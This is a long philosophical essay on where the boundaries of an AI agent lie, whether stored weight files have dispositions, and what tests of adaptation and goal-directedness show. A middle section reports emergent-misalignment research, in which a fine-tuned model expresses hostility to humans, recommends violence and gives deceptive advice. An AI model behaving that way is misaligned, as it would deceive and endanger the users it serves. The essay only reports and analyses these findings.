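The definition of a bounded agent gives one reason to prefer some boundaries to others. An agent's next state has to follow from its current state, its last action and its latest observation. If only the system revises its library, the library can be part of its state and so fall inside the boundary. But if an employee can also edit the files, those edits don't follow from anything in the agent, so they have to come in from outside the boundary as observations.

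The harness can matter almost as much as the model. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared published results on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which systems repair real software. Scores differed by up to 19.4 percentage points between the best and worst harnesses for the same model, and by 22.8 points between Claude models in the same harness. If the agent is the network alone, the first comparison is between one agent's results in better and worse surroundings, but if the agent includes the harness, it is between different agents. The scores are the same on either view, and a company that wants to know which system it can trust with its code has to test the model and the harness together.

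### Four conditions and a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from the boundary to agency itself. They adapt Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into a list of four, and argue that whether a system meets each one depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

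*Individuality* requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person uses a stick that may count as part of the person or part of the environment, depending on the activity. But moving the boundary seems to change which system we are asking about. "Is the person an agent?" and "Is the person with the stick an agent?" are different questions, and each might have an answer that doesn't depend on a frame. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their case doesn't rest on individuality alone.

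The *source of action* condition requires that a system's actions originate in the system. A bird's wingbeats originate in the bird, but the fall of a wall hit by a wrecking ball doesn't originate in the wall. Applying this condition requires a description of causes and effects, and the answer can depend on which variables the description includes. Some choices of variables are worse than others, though. For example, we can't use a description of the falling wall that leaves out the ball to predict what would happen if the crane stopped. Abel and colleagues also claim only that in some cases two plausible sets of variables give different answers.

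*Normativity* requires a goal, but Abel and colleagues point out that we can describe anything with outputs as if it had one. For instance, we could say a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. They also cite research on inferring goals from behaviour, which shows that any behaviour is consistent with a reward that is always zero. We therefore need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones, such as whether attributing the goal helps us predict what the system will do.

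But needing a principle doesn't make the choice of principle arbitrary. Suppose one heater has the controller and another stays on for half of every hour, and both keep their rooms near 20 degrees in calm weather. We could say that each has the goal of keeping its room at 20 degrees. If somebody opens a window, the controller runs its heater for longer, as that goal predicts. The other heater keeps to its schedule, so attributing the goal to it gives the wrong prediction.

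*Adaptivity* requires that the system change its behaviour in response to its inputs, but what counts as a change depends on the comparison. A controller that switches between on and off can seem adaptive, yet it also follows one fixed rule. Abel and colleagues rely on the theorem about base agents from the continual-learning paper, which shows that the same system can keep switching or never switch, depending on which base agents are chosen.

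The two papers, which have four authors in common, differ on how much this dependence matters. The 2025 paper calls the choice of frame arbitrary. In the 2023 paper, Abel and colleagues argued that the dependence did not make their definition of learning empty, because in practice the designers of a neural network choose an architecture they have the resources to run and a method for changing its weights, such as gradient descent, and these choices determine a natural set of base agents. For a language model, this is a good reason to say that training changed the agent's policy and that a conversation does not, even though the mathematics also allows another description.

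The conclusion that agency always depends on a frame also doesn't follow from the four claims. Even if a rock meets each condition in some frame, it may not meet all four in any single reasonable frame. It would then not be an agent, whichever reasonable frame we chose. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof of their main claim, no mathematical definition of a frame and no settled principle for choosing one.

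### Whether the question is only about words

If agency depends on a frame, people who disagree about whether a model is an agent may be using different frames. Their dispute may then be merely verbal, meaning that they agree on all the facts and differ only about how to use the word "agent".

Dependence on a frame doesn't by itself have this result. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train travelling at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Each figure is correct in its frame, and 50 would be wrong in both. Similarly, once we have chosen what to include in a system and what to count as a goal, experiments can show whether the system pursues that goal when conditions change. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have an exact rule for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has a similar rule for agency.

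The dispute over whether a skill library belongs to the agent looks largely verbal. Two engineers could agree about every file, every forward pass and every effect of the library on the system's behaviour, and still draw the boundary in different places. They could describe the system just as fully without the word "agent". By contrast, if one engineer expects a system to work around a broken tool and another expects it to give up, they disagree about what will happen, whatever they call the system.

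Even though we choose the frame, some candidates are better than others. Suppose we draw the boundary around only the disk that holds a parameter file. The disk receives requests for data and returns what is stored at the requested address, so it has inputs and outputs, and we could write its behavior as a function from histories to actions. But that would be the function of a storage device, and the disk would return photographs by the same rule. To get the language model's function, we have to extend the boundary to include something that can run the network.

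## Does a stored file have behavioural dispositions?

A stored parameter file doesn't answer questions. The disk just returns its contents when they are read, as it would with a photograph. But a thing can have a disposition without showing it, as a glass is fragile even while it sits unbroken in a cupboard. Someone who thinks the agent is the file, which persists between runs, could say that the file already has all its dispositions and that running it only lets them show. Whether this is right depends on what it takes to have a disposition.

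### When a glass counts as fragile

Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all accepted what philosophers now call the simple conditional analysis. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, states it roughly like this:

x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if it underwent s.

Lewis thought that the philosopher C. B. Martin had refuted this analysis with an example. An electrical wire is dead, but a device makes it live the moment a conductor touches it. The wire would therefore conduct electricity if touched, although it is not disposed to do so while nothing is touching it. Martin also described the device working in reverse, cutting off a live wire at the moment of contact. He called the device an "electro-fink", and a disposition is *finkish* if it would disappear as soon as anyone tested it.

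A *mask*, by contrast, leaves the disposition in place but blocks the process that would manifest it. A fragile glass wrapped in thick packing won't break when struck, even though its structure is the same as before.

An installed language model could be subject to a fink, such as a program that wipes the weights from memory as soon as a certain question arrives. It could also be subject to a mask, such as a filter that deletes certain answers before the user sees them. If the model keeps writing recipes for poison and the filter keeps deleting them, it would be odd to say that the model has no disposition to write them.

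A disk in a drawer differs from a glass whose wrapping masks its fragility. If we unwrap the glass, a blow will break it, but a disk taken out of the drawer still won't answer anything until we add something. This doesn't settle whether the stored file has a disposition to answer, because a match on the Moon also needs something added before it will light, and most people would still call it flammable. The difference is that the match itself burns once we supply oxygen, whereas if we supply a program and a computer, the computer does the multiplying, using a copy of the parameters in its own memory.

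Lewis repaired the simple analysis by requiring the thing to have an intrinsic property, meaning one that doesn't depend on its surroundings, that would help cause the response. If the thing kept this property for long enough, the property and the stimulus would together cause the response. The property must also be everything the thing itself contributes to causing it. This deals with finks, because a live wire has such a property even if a device would remove it. Schlosser says in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that it doesn't deal with masks, though he thinks a reformulation could.

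Lewis's version helps with the common arrangement where a server keeps a rarely used model on disk and loads it only when a question arrives. On the simple analysis, the file could be said to have a disposition to answer, since an answer follows whenever somebody asks. An identical file on an unplugged drive would lack that disposition, so plugging in the drive would give the file a new one. On Lewis's version, the clearest bearer of the disposition is the server. If the weights are on its own disk, it already has everything it must contribute to the answer, and loading them is the first stage of its response. If it has to fetch them from another company's machine, it lacks the disposition until they arrive, much as the dead wire lacks its disposition until the device acts.

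### The same bytes in another program

Someone who thinks a stored file has dispositions can choose a different stimulus. Perhaps the file is disposed to produce an answer when *a suitable program runs it* on a question. This is true of a copy in a drawer as well as one on a server.

The difficulty is the word "suitable". Microgpt's file gives a different function when it is run with two attention heads instead of four. An audio program could play the same numbers as noise, and a program that expects another format would fail to open the file. If behaviour changes this much while the bytes stay the same, it seems wrong to attribute the behavioural dispositions to the bytes.

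Allowing any program would create a worse problem. Suppose a file of holiday photographs is exactly as long as the weights of Kimi K3. Somebody could write a program that stores the differences between the two files, adds them to the photographs and runs the result. The photo file would then be disposed to produce answers about French history as good as Kimi K3's. So would every other file of that length, and the disposition would not distinguish a language model's weights from any of them.

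Lewis discusses a similar case, in which a man who hates styrofoam tears up a styrofoam dish whenever he hears someone strike it. The dish would end up broken if struck, but calling it fragile would be misleading at best. Lewis explains that fragile things break by a certain direct and standard process, and being torn up by the man is not that process. The program with the list of differences is like the man, because it supplies the answers and the photographs could have been anything.

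Karpathy's code is a standard language-model program. It is short, contains no names, and would run just as well with weights trained on the names of towns. If an engineer swapped in those weights and kept the program, the output would change from people's names to town names. The weights file therefore makes a special contribution to the output, though only in combination with a certain kind of program.

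### Keys and locks

A thing can have a disposition that depends on something outside it. Sydney Shoemaker's example is a key that is disposed to open his front door. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses that disposition, though the key itself hasn't changed. Jennifer McKitrick concludes from cases like this that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that two identical things can differ in them because their surroundings differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among her other examples vulnerability, visibility and weight, which is lower for an astronaut on the Moon than on Earth.

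Opponents say that the key only ever had a disposition to open locks of a certain type, and that it keeps this disposition when the locksmith changes the lock. In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) replies to McKitrick partly by appealing to the intuition that an object would still have dispositions if nothing else existed. A key alone in the universe would still be the right shape for a certain kind of lock. Park counts Lewis, Mark Johnston and George Molnar among those who hold that all dispositions are intrinsic.

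The argument from the runtime doesn't show that a stored file has no dispositions, because the file has some disposition on either view. On McKitrick's, it could be disposed to produce answers, but only while the right programs and machines exist. On Park's, it would still be disposed to produce answers *in combination with* a certain kind of program, even if no such program existed.

A file may be disposed to make a computer answer questions without being disposed to answer them itself. Lewis imagines a disc that would cause him to have a sensation of yellow if they came together. We could call this a disposition of the disc to influence him, a disposition of his to respond, or a disposition of the pair, and Lewis thinks that in simple cases it doesn't matter which we say. It does matter for agency, because being disposed to cause a sensation is different from being disposed to have one.

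Another of Lewis's examples is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist whose very big brother is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt. We still wouldn't say that Willie has a dangerous disposition, because the property that would cause the harm is intrinsic to his brother.

The file and the computer both contribute to the answer, unlike Willie in "Finkish Dispositions", a weakling who is dangerous to mess with only because his big brother would retaliate. The computer does the physical work, and would do it for any weights of the right shape, but the weights determine whether the answer is "Paris" or "Rome". This is a reason to attribute the disposition to answer to the two together, which form one machine once the computer has loaded the weights.

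### Being able to learn and being able to act

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguishes two ways somebody can be a knower before using any knowledge. A child who has never studied grammar is a knower only in the sense of being able to learn it. An adult who has studied grammar knows it even while thinking about something else. Commentators call the child's condition first potentiality and the adult's second potentiality. The child has to change by learning before using the knowledge, whereas the adult can use it at will if nothing outside interferes.

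A network with random weights resembles the child, since it needs training before it can do anything useful. A trained file resembles the adult in that it needs no more training and running it doesn't change its parameters. But the adult can start thinking about grammar at any moment, while the file can't run until somebody loads it, so the file doesn't fit either description well.

The distinction works better for the computer, which can acquire the ability to answer questions before it has the weights, and once it has them needs only a question to exercise that ability. On this view, loading a file is a very fast kind of learning, and the file corresponds to what the adult has learned. This agrees with the earlier comparison between the weights and a doctor's art.

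A pianist without a piano still has the ability to play, so an ability can survive the loss of the means to use it. A defender of the file might argue that its dispositions survive in storage in the same way. But the pianist keeps the hands, ears and memory that make up most of the skill, and lacks only an instrument. A stored file lacks whatever would carry out the computation. It is more like the punched paper roll of a player piano, which determines the notes but needs the piano's mechanism to play them.

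### Einstein's brain in a book

Unlike a paper roll, which gives the same tune every time, a model's weights can lead to a different answer for every question. In *A Conversation with Einstein's Brain* (1981), Douglas Hofstadter imagined a record more like the weights, an enormous book with a page for every neuron in Einstein's brain. Each page gives numbers for how easily that neuron fires and how strongly it affects the neurons connected to it.

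To ask Einstein something, a reader works out which neurons the sound of the question would have set off. The reader then follows the numbers from page to page and converts the activity of the neurons that control speech into words. If the record and the instructions are accurate, those words are what Einstein would have said.

The closed book is very like a parameter file. It fixes an answer to every question anybody might put to Einstein, but it seems strange to call it witty or disposed to make jokes while it sits on a shelf. It would be just as strange to credit the reader, who may know no physics and not get the jokes. If anything is disposed to answer as Einstein would, the best candidate is the book together with a reader who is ready to use it. (Whether such a pair would have a mind is another matter.)

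The example is stranger than it needs to be because a human reader would take a very long time over one sentence. A functionalist can fairly say that speed makes no difference, but someone would still have to read the book, however fast they were.

The parameter file is also a worse candidate than Hofstadter's book because conversation doesn't change it. The book includes numbers for how to revise its other numbers when a neuron fires, so the reader alters it as the conversation goes on, and anyone who came back a year later would meet an Einstein who had changed. With a language model, the changes go into the context and the cache, and every new conversation starts from the same weights.

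### The basis and the bearer

A glass breaks because of how its molecules hold together. This structure is the fragility's categorical basis, which many philosophers also call the causal basis. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, define the basis as the property, or group of properties, that is enough to bring about the manifestation when the stimulus occurs. The bearer is the thing that has the disposition, in this case the glass rather than the arrangement of its molecules.

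David Armstrong held that a disposition is the same property as its basis. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson disagreed, partly because different things can be fragile for different reasons, such as an irregular atomic structure or weak bonds between molecules. They took fragility to be the distinct property of having *some* basis of the right kind.

The two heater controllers illustrate their argument, since they store different numbers but are both disposed to switch the heater on below 20 degrees. The disposition therefore can't simply be the numbers. But on Armstrong's view too, it is the glass that breaks, not its structure.

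What the weights explain is easily confused with what they are disposed to do. If one model flatters its users and another of the same design doesn't, their weights explain the difference, but it doesn't follow that the weights are disposed to flatter anybody. Even in an installed model, the weights are only part of the basis of the disposition, since the code specifies the number of attention heads.

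Even if a stored file has dispositions in an everyday sense, this does little to show that it is an agent. Friend and Kimpton-Nye distinguish dispositions, which are fairly uncontroversial properties of things that are disposed in certain ways, from powers, which are hypothetical properties that philosophers posit to explain such behaviour. The argument that an agent is a substance relied on powers, specifically the power to do the whole action. A file that is disposed to make a computer send an email has, at most, a power to contribute to the sending.

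### Changing a character by changing the weights

If the weights are most of the basis, changing them should change how the model behaves. It does, sometimes far more than anyone intended. Jan Betley and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. When they then asked it about other things, it expressed hostility to humanity, recommended violence and gave deceptive advice. They called this emergent misalignment.

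Betley and colleagues' original paper found the effect in about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to a selected set of questions, while Beckmann and Butlin give a rate of 50%, compared with 0% for models fine-tuned on secure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that the effect didn't arise when the training data presented the insecure code as educational, so the flaws alone don't seem to produce it. One explanation is that training on unexplained flaws pushes the model towards a character who would plant them.

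An analysis based only on whether a model *would* respond in a certain way doesn't fit one that gives such answers a fifth of the time. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman suggested that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. On their account, the fine-tuned model is more disposed to recommend violence than the original. The account also explains why people disagree about stored files. A file almost never leads to an answer if the relevant cases include every place it might be when someone asks a question, such as a drawer. If they include only cases in which a standard program is running the file, it responds in the same proportion of cases as an installed model.

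A model fine-tuned to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files went on to suggest Hitler when asked whom to invite to dinner. Beckmann and Butlin argue that flawed code could not have taught the model this answer, so the weights must already have contained what was needed to produce it, and fine-tuning made it easier to reach. Experiments on the model's activations support this. Researchers have found directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as malice. Shifting the activations along such a direction makes a model behave badly, and shifting them the opposite way suppresses the behaviour. Some simple kinds of fine-tuning can have exactly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations in every forward pass.

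### Changing it without touching the weights

A model's character can also change a great deal while its weights stay the same. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. For each role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. They averaged the activations over the answers that were sufficiently in character, which gave them a long list of numbers for each role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these lists differed most.

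Very few directions were needed to account for most of the differences between roles. Beckmann and Butlin give the number that it took to reach 70% of the variance in each model:

| Model | Components |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 |

The leading direction was similar in all three models. Characters such as ghosts, bards and tricksters were at one end, and evaluators and consultants were at the other, along with the models' usual helpful manner. Lu and colleagues used this contrast to define the Assistant Axis. When they told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it in China. When they shifted its activations away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo.

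In ordinary chats, these few directions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think much of the rest reflects the content and wording of the answers. The 275 roles were also a particular selection, which the researchers drew up with the help of another language model.

Conversation alone can move a model along the axis. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models under test stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user was in emotional distress or wanted to discuss the nature of AI.

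The user's latest message predicted well where the model's next answer would fall on the axis, scoring between 0.53 and 0.77 on a scale from 0 (no prediction) to 1 (perfect prediction). It scored only 0.10 for predicting how far the model would move from its previous position. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. If the position depended only on the latest message, a persona would be a reaction to that message rather than something that lasts through a conversation.

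Beckmann and Butlin tested whether anything does last. They took a conversation in which Qwen had come to speak as a mysterious conscious being and edited the KV cache. In 16 of the model's 64 layers, they shifted the saved keys and values by about 15% towards the assistant end, only at the positions of the model's own words. They did not change the weights or the transcript.

They then asked "who are you?" ten times with each version of the cache. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original cache and a language model every time with the edited one. They also asked twelve other questions about experience, morality and safety, ten times each. Another model scored the answers from 0 for the ordinary assistant to 9 for the mysterious being, and the average fell from 5.5 to 2.1 with the edited cache.

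These results come from a single model, and Beckmann and Butlin call them preliminary. They are compatible with what Lu and colleagues found, because the latest message can be the best single predictor without being the only influence. In the cache experiment, the latest message was the same in both versions. The edit also didn't reduce the score to 0, perhaps because the strange conversation was still in the transcript.

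Together with emergent misalignment, these experiments suggest that the weights hold a range of characters and the running state determines which one appears. The weights alone are therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave in a particular conversation. A company that tested a model only on coding questions could release the same file to distressed users and see quite different behaviour.

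It is harder to say which thing has the dispositions of the selected character. Two servers could have the same weights and the same transcript, but one has the original cache and the other has the edited cache. Even before anyone asks them who they are, they are disposed to give different answers. Lewis held that exact duplicates have the same dispositions if the laws of nature are the same. The two sets of weights are duplicates, so on his principle they have the same dispositions, and the difference must belong to something that includes the cache, such as the running instance.

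Someone who thinks the weights have dispositions could reply that the cache is part of the stimulus. Both sets of weights would then have the same disposition, which is to produce claims to be a ghost when combined with one cache and claims to be a language model when combined with the other. This is consistent, just as someone who is shy at work and loud at home can have one steady character that shows itself differently in different company. But the cache is less like company than like a mood or a belief, because it stays in place between questions and the model's earlier computation produced it.

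## What a system needs beyond dispositions to be an agent

Nobody thinks a fragile glass is an agent, though it has a disposition, so even if a stored parameter file has dispositions, they aren't enough to make it an agent. Requiring two-way powers (powers to act or refrain from acting), or metabolism or some other form of self-maintenance, would exclude the glass. But either requirement would also exclude nearly all software, so neither helps us choose between the file, the run and the policy. Some less demanding proposals do help, because they make agency depend on whether a system would act differently if its actions had different results, whether goals help to explain what it does, and what happens inside it when it acts.

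### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would sit there in the same way if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent in this sense. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit, by contrast, would probably charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

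Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese by arriving on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there:

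Choosing right: (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

Choosing left: (0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.30

If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, the two results swap, and a mouse trying to get the cheese should start choosing left. It should also choose left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets bad enough that the mouse slips three times out of four. Choosing left then succeeds with probability (0.25 × 0.1) + (0.75 × 0.9) = 0.70.

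The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues make this precise with repeated trials. The experimenter changes the odds for a long series of trials, lets the mouse learn, and then looks at the behavior it has settled on. Moving the cheese for a single trial wouldn't be a fair test, because the mouse would have had no way to learn of it.

Similar experiments can distinguish a goal from the means to it. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of the mouse's final position. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm that uses the results of many such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals.

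The algorithm provably gives the right answer under certain assumptions, one of which is that agents choose optimally after every change. Real mice and real software don't, so a system that fails to adapt may still be an agent that learns slowly.

### A heater that cools

The heater controller with the stored numbers −1 and 20 does badly on this test. Suppose an engineer replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room by 1 degree per minute. At 18 degrees the sum is still 2, so the controller switches the unit on. The readings go 18, 17, 16 and so on, and the unit stays on because each reading is further below 20 than the last.

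Kenton and colleagues also conclude that a thermostat isn't an agent by itself, but they count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known its actions would have different effects. They treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Training would have produced a different policy if the environment had worked differently, so the training process adapts and is an agent by their definition. Once training ends, the policy is frozen and generally won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, so it usually isn't an agent.

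Simple systems may get much of their apparent purpose from whatever made them, but it is awkward to say that their maker is what acts now. If a frozen model emails a customer today, perhaps a year after its training ended, it would be odd to say that the training sent the email. Similarly, a spider builds its own web, even though evolution gave it its instincts and would have given it different ones in a world with different dangers.

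A small change also makes the controller adapt. Suppose it multiplies its sum by a number s, which starts at 1, and changes s to −1 if the room is colder after the unit has been on for five minutes. The cooling unit brings the room from 18 degrees down to 13. The sum is then 7, but multiplying it by −1 gives −7, so the unit switches off. If the room later warms up to 22, the sum is −2, the result is 2, and the unit comes on and cools the room, so the controller now works as an air conditioner.

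(It isn't a very good learner. With an ordinary heater and a window open in January, the room might also be colder after five minutes, and the controller would switch off the heating.)

The stored numbers are still −1 and 20. Only s has changed, and s is part of the controller's running state, just as the context is part of a language model's running state. A system with frozen parameters can therefore change its behavior when its actions start to have different results.

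### Learning while the weights stay fixed

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) defines in-context reinforcement learning as a model with fixed parameters using its history of interaction to work out the hidden structure of a task and choose better actions. Because the parameters don't change, any improvement has to come through the growing context.

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) describe an experiment similar to the mouse example. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on many 5 by 5 grids, each with a reward hidden in one square. For each grid, a separate program first wandered around and recorded its positions, its actions and whether it found the reward. Training adjusted the transformer's weights so that it would predict the best next move from this record and a starting square.

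Fang and Rajan then froze the weights and tested the transformer on new grids. The reward was in a new place, and each square was represented by ten numbers the transformer had never seen. It started at least six steps from the reward and had 15 moves. Once the record included a single encounter with the reward, the transformer's average score was close to the maximum. In over 60% of tests it took a shortcut that wasn't in the record, compared with 2% for a policy that moved at random. Two standard learning programs trained on the same records did worse.

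If somebody moves the reward and supplies a new record, the transformer goes to the new place with the same weights. This is a good counterexample to the claim that frozen policies don't adapt, though Kenton and colleagues allow for exceptions by making that claim only "in general". A mouse's ability to learn also had an earlier source, so they couldn't dismiss the transformer's ability just because it came from training. A more important difference from the mouse is that another program did the exploring that produced the transformer's evidence about its world.

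Mathematical work also explains how a fixed network could learn during a run. Earlier work showed that, with certain weights, each layer of a simplified transformer carries out one step of temporal difference learning, a standard method for estimating how much reward will follow from a situation. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) proved that no other weights would do better on the training objective. Training a network only to predict well can therefore favour weights that make it learn as it runs. The proof covers estimating rewards but not choosing actions.

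### Do language models learn from rewards?

The evidence about language models is more mixed. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 100 puzzles that require combining four numbers to make 24. GPT-4.1 scored its own attempts by judging how likely each step was to lead to 24. The researchers' program added each attempt and its scores to the context before GPT-4.1 tried again, for 50 rounds in all. GPT-4.1 eventually solved 90% of the puzzles, compared with 49% when the program took the best of many independent attempts.

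Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, found that when a model appears to learn from reward, the scores given to earlier attempts may matter much less than the attempts themselves. They showed models earlier attempts at programming problems with the scores reversed, so that the best attempts appeared to be the worst, and the models mostly carried on as before. Seeing earlier attempts with their true scores helped in 147 of 360 combinations of a model and a problem, but the true scores worked better than both reversed and random ones in only 14 of those 147.

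In a further test with one of the models, Kwon and colleagues found that including earlier attempts in the model's context made it repeat them more often. The share of its programs that matched a stored attempt rose from 16.3% to 34.3%, even when the context contained no scores.

These models adapted little to the scores, but they may still have had a goal. The task description specified what the program should do, and a human programmer might well trust it over conflicting scores. Song and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 did worse when they set every score to zero, so the effect of rewards may depend on the model and the task.

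A harder test changes the task partway through. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes such a test of Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. One of two options was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swapped halfway through. Centaur shifted only weakly away from the option that had become worse, and its behaviour varied a lot between runs. After a swap like this, the older part of the context is misleading. Run and Ding point out that a model that improves on new tasks may still be bad at recovering from a change.

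Other models with frozen weights differ just as much in how well they adapt. In *S1CogBench*, Hou (2026) tested models that return a single decision instead of writing text. On a task where they could use feedback to learn which of three responses was correct, Nox scored 86.3% and Laya scored 34.9%, while guessing would give 33.3%. We can't tell whether a system adapts just from knowing that its weights are frozen.

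### What passes the adaptation test

A parameter file stored in a drawer doesn't pass, because moving the cheese has no effect on it. A run passes only if the results of its actions get back into the context. If the software deletes each result, the model gets no information that the cheese has moved, and it will keep choosing the same side. The best candidate for an agent is therefore the run with its feedback. Run and Ding similarly treat the frozen model as only one part of the system that adapts, along with whatever decides what goes into the context.

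Whether the policy passes depends on how we define it. A rule from the latest observation to an action changes as the record grows, but a function from whole histories to actions, which is how Abel and colleagues define an agent, never changes because it already covers every possible record. The choice between these definitions is one of the choices behind their claim that agency depends on a frame.

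However, the adaptation test doesn't show that the agent is a process. It concerns what a system *would* do if its actions had different results, and a single run in a single world can't settle that. A system passes if it is disposed to acquire new dispositions when the old ones stop working. A server that has loaded the weights and is waiting for a message can have this disposition too, provided its software will feed results back.

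The best objection to the test is that some animals seem to act without being able to adapt in this way. A newly hatched sea turtle crawls towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually the sea. Hotel lights can lead it inland, and it may die before it learns anything. We would naturally say that the turtle was trying to reach the sea and failed. Kenton and colleagues could count the turtle together with its evolution as an agent, but it was the turtle that crawled, not its evolution. Meanwhile, the heater controller with its extra number s passes the test for at least one kind of change.

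van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a stricter threshold. They hold that what an agent does is always influenced by what it has learned and achieved as an individual, as well as by its abilities and surroundings. A single-celled organism that responds to light just as all its kind do therefore isn't an agent. They concluded that the language models of 2024 weren't agents either, but suggested that a model with a memory and suitable tools might become one. Many systems now have both. On this proposal, a system that keeps notes on its past work is a better candidate than a model starting a new conversation.

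### When goals explain what a system does

Another way to separate agents from glasses is to see whether it helps to think of them as having goals. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. We could predict a chess computer's move by working out the currents in its circuits, which Dennett called the physical stance, or by studying how its program is supposed to work, which he called the design stance. We could also assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and predict that it will take an undefended queen. This is the intentional stance, and it is often the only one a human can use when playing a strong chess program.

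Dennett's view is that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. Attributing them must also explain that behaviour better than treating the system as a physical object or an artefact does. Without this condition, everything would count as having beliefs and desires. Dennett considered a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but we already knew that, so the beliefs and desires add nothing. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the same reply to the worry that thermometers would count.

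"Agents and Devices" (2018), by Laurent Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind, describes how an observer can use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. The first is that the system is a device that follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and the second is that it is an agent that chooses actions to achieve a goal.

Suppose we watch a robot make ten moves across a room. The best explanation by a goal gives each move a probability of 0.8, and the best explanation by a simple rule gives each move 0.5. The whole path is then (0.8 / 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 110 times as likely under the goal as under the rule. If we initially thought the two explanations equally probable, we should now assign a probability of 110/111, or about 0.99, to the robot being an agent.

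Kenton and colleagues argue that this method fails when a system makes only one choice between two options, because the behaviour is already so simple that attributing a goal to the system can't shorten its description. They also object that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it could classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. The rock behaves as if it wanted to stop the water, and we have to consider what it would do in a wider pipe to see that it has no such goal.

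### Whose goals are they?

For language models, it matters which thing's behaviour the goals are supposed to explain. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman think that thing should usually be a single conversation. In a comment on a blog post by pauldfr, Goldstein summarises their view as "objective interpretationism". On this view, beliefs and desires exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour, just as tectonic plates exist if they are part of the best theory of geology, which they are if they help to explain the geological data.

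Goldstein argues that different conversations with a model involve different personas, and that each conversation can be its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. On this view, people have been wrong to look for one set of beliefs and desires for the whole model.

The two assistants haggling over the used car fit this view. An observer who knows only which model is making an offer can predict no better than chance whether it will push the price up or down, but one who also knows that the instance is working for the buyer will almost always be right.

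Some goals explain what a model does across conversations. If it refuses to help forge a car's service history whether it is working for the buyer or the seller, we can predict the refusal without knowing which side it is on. So explanation by goals applies at more than one level. We can attribute goals that come from the user to the instance, and those that come from training to the model or one of its personas.

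A stored file does poorly on this test. We can predict what will happen to a disk in a drawer by knowing whether anyone will open the drawer. Assuming that the file wants to be helpful doesn't improve the prediction, just as assuming that a lectern wants to stay where it is doesn't help predict that it will. A run does well if it is long enough for a goal to explain several steps, which usually rules out a single forward pass. A policy also does well because it includes what the system would do in situations that never arise, and that behavior distinguishes a system with a goal from one, such as a rock, that reaches an outcome by chance.

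The main objection is that whether an explanation is useful depends on who needs it. Dennett imagined Martians clever enough to predict every human movement from physics alone. They wouldn't need to mention desires, but people would still have them. Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. They might predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move to place an order for shares, but not see that a phone call would have had the same effect on the market. Physics alone doesn't group these movements together as ways of buying shares.

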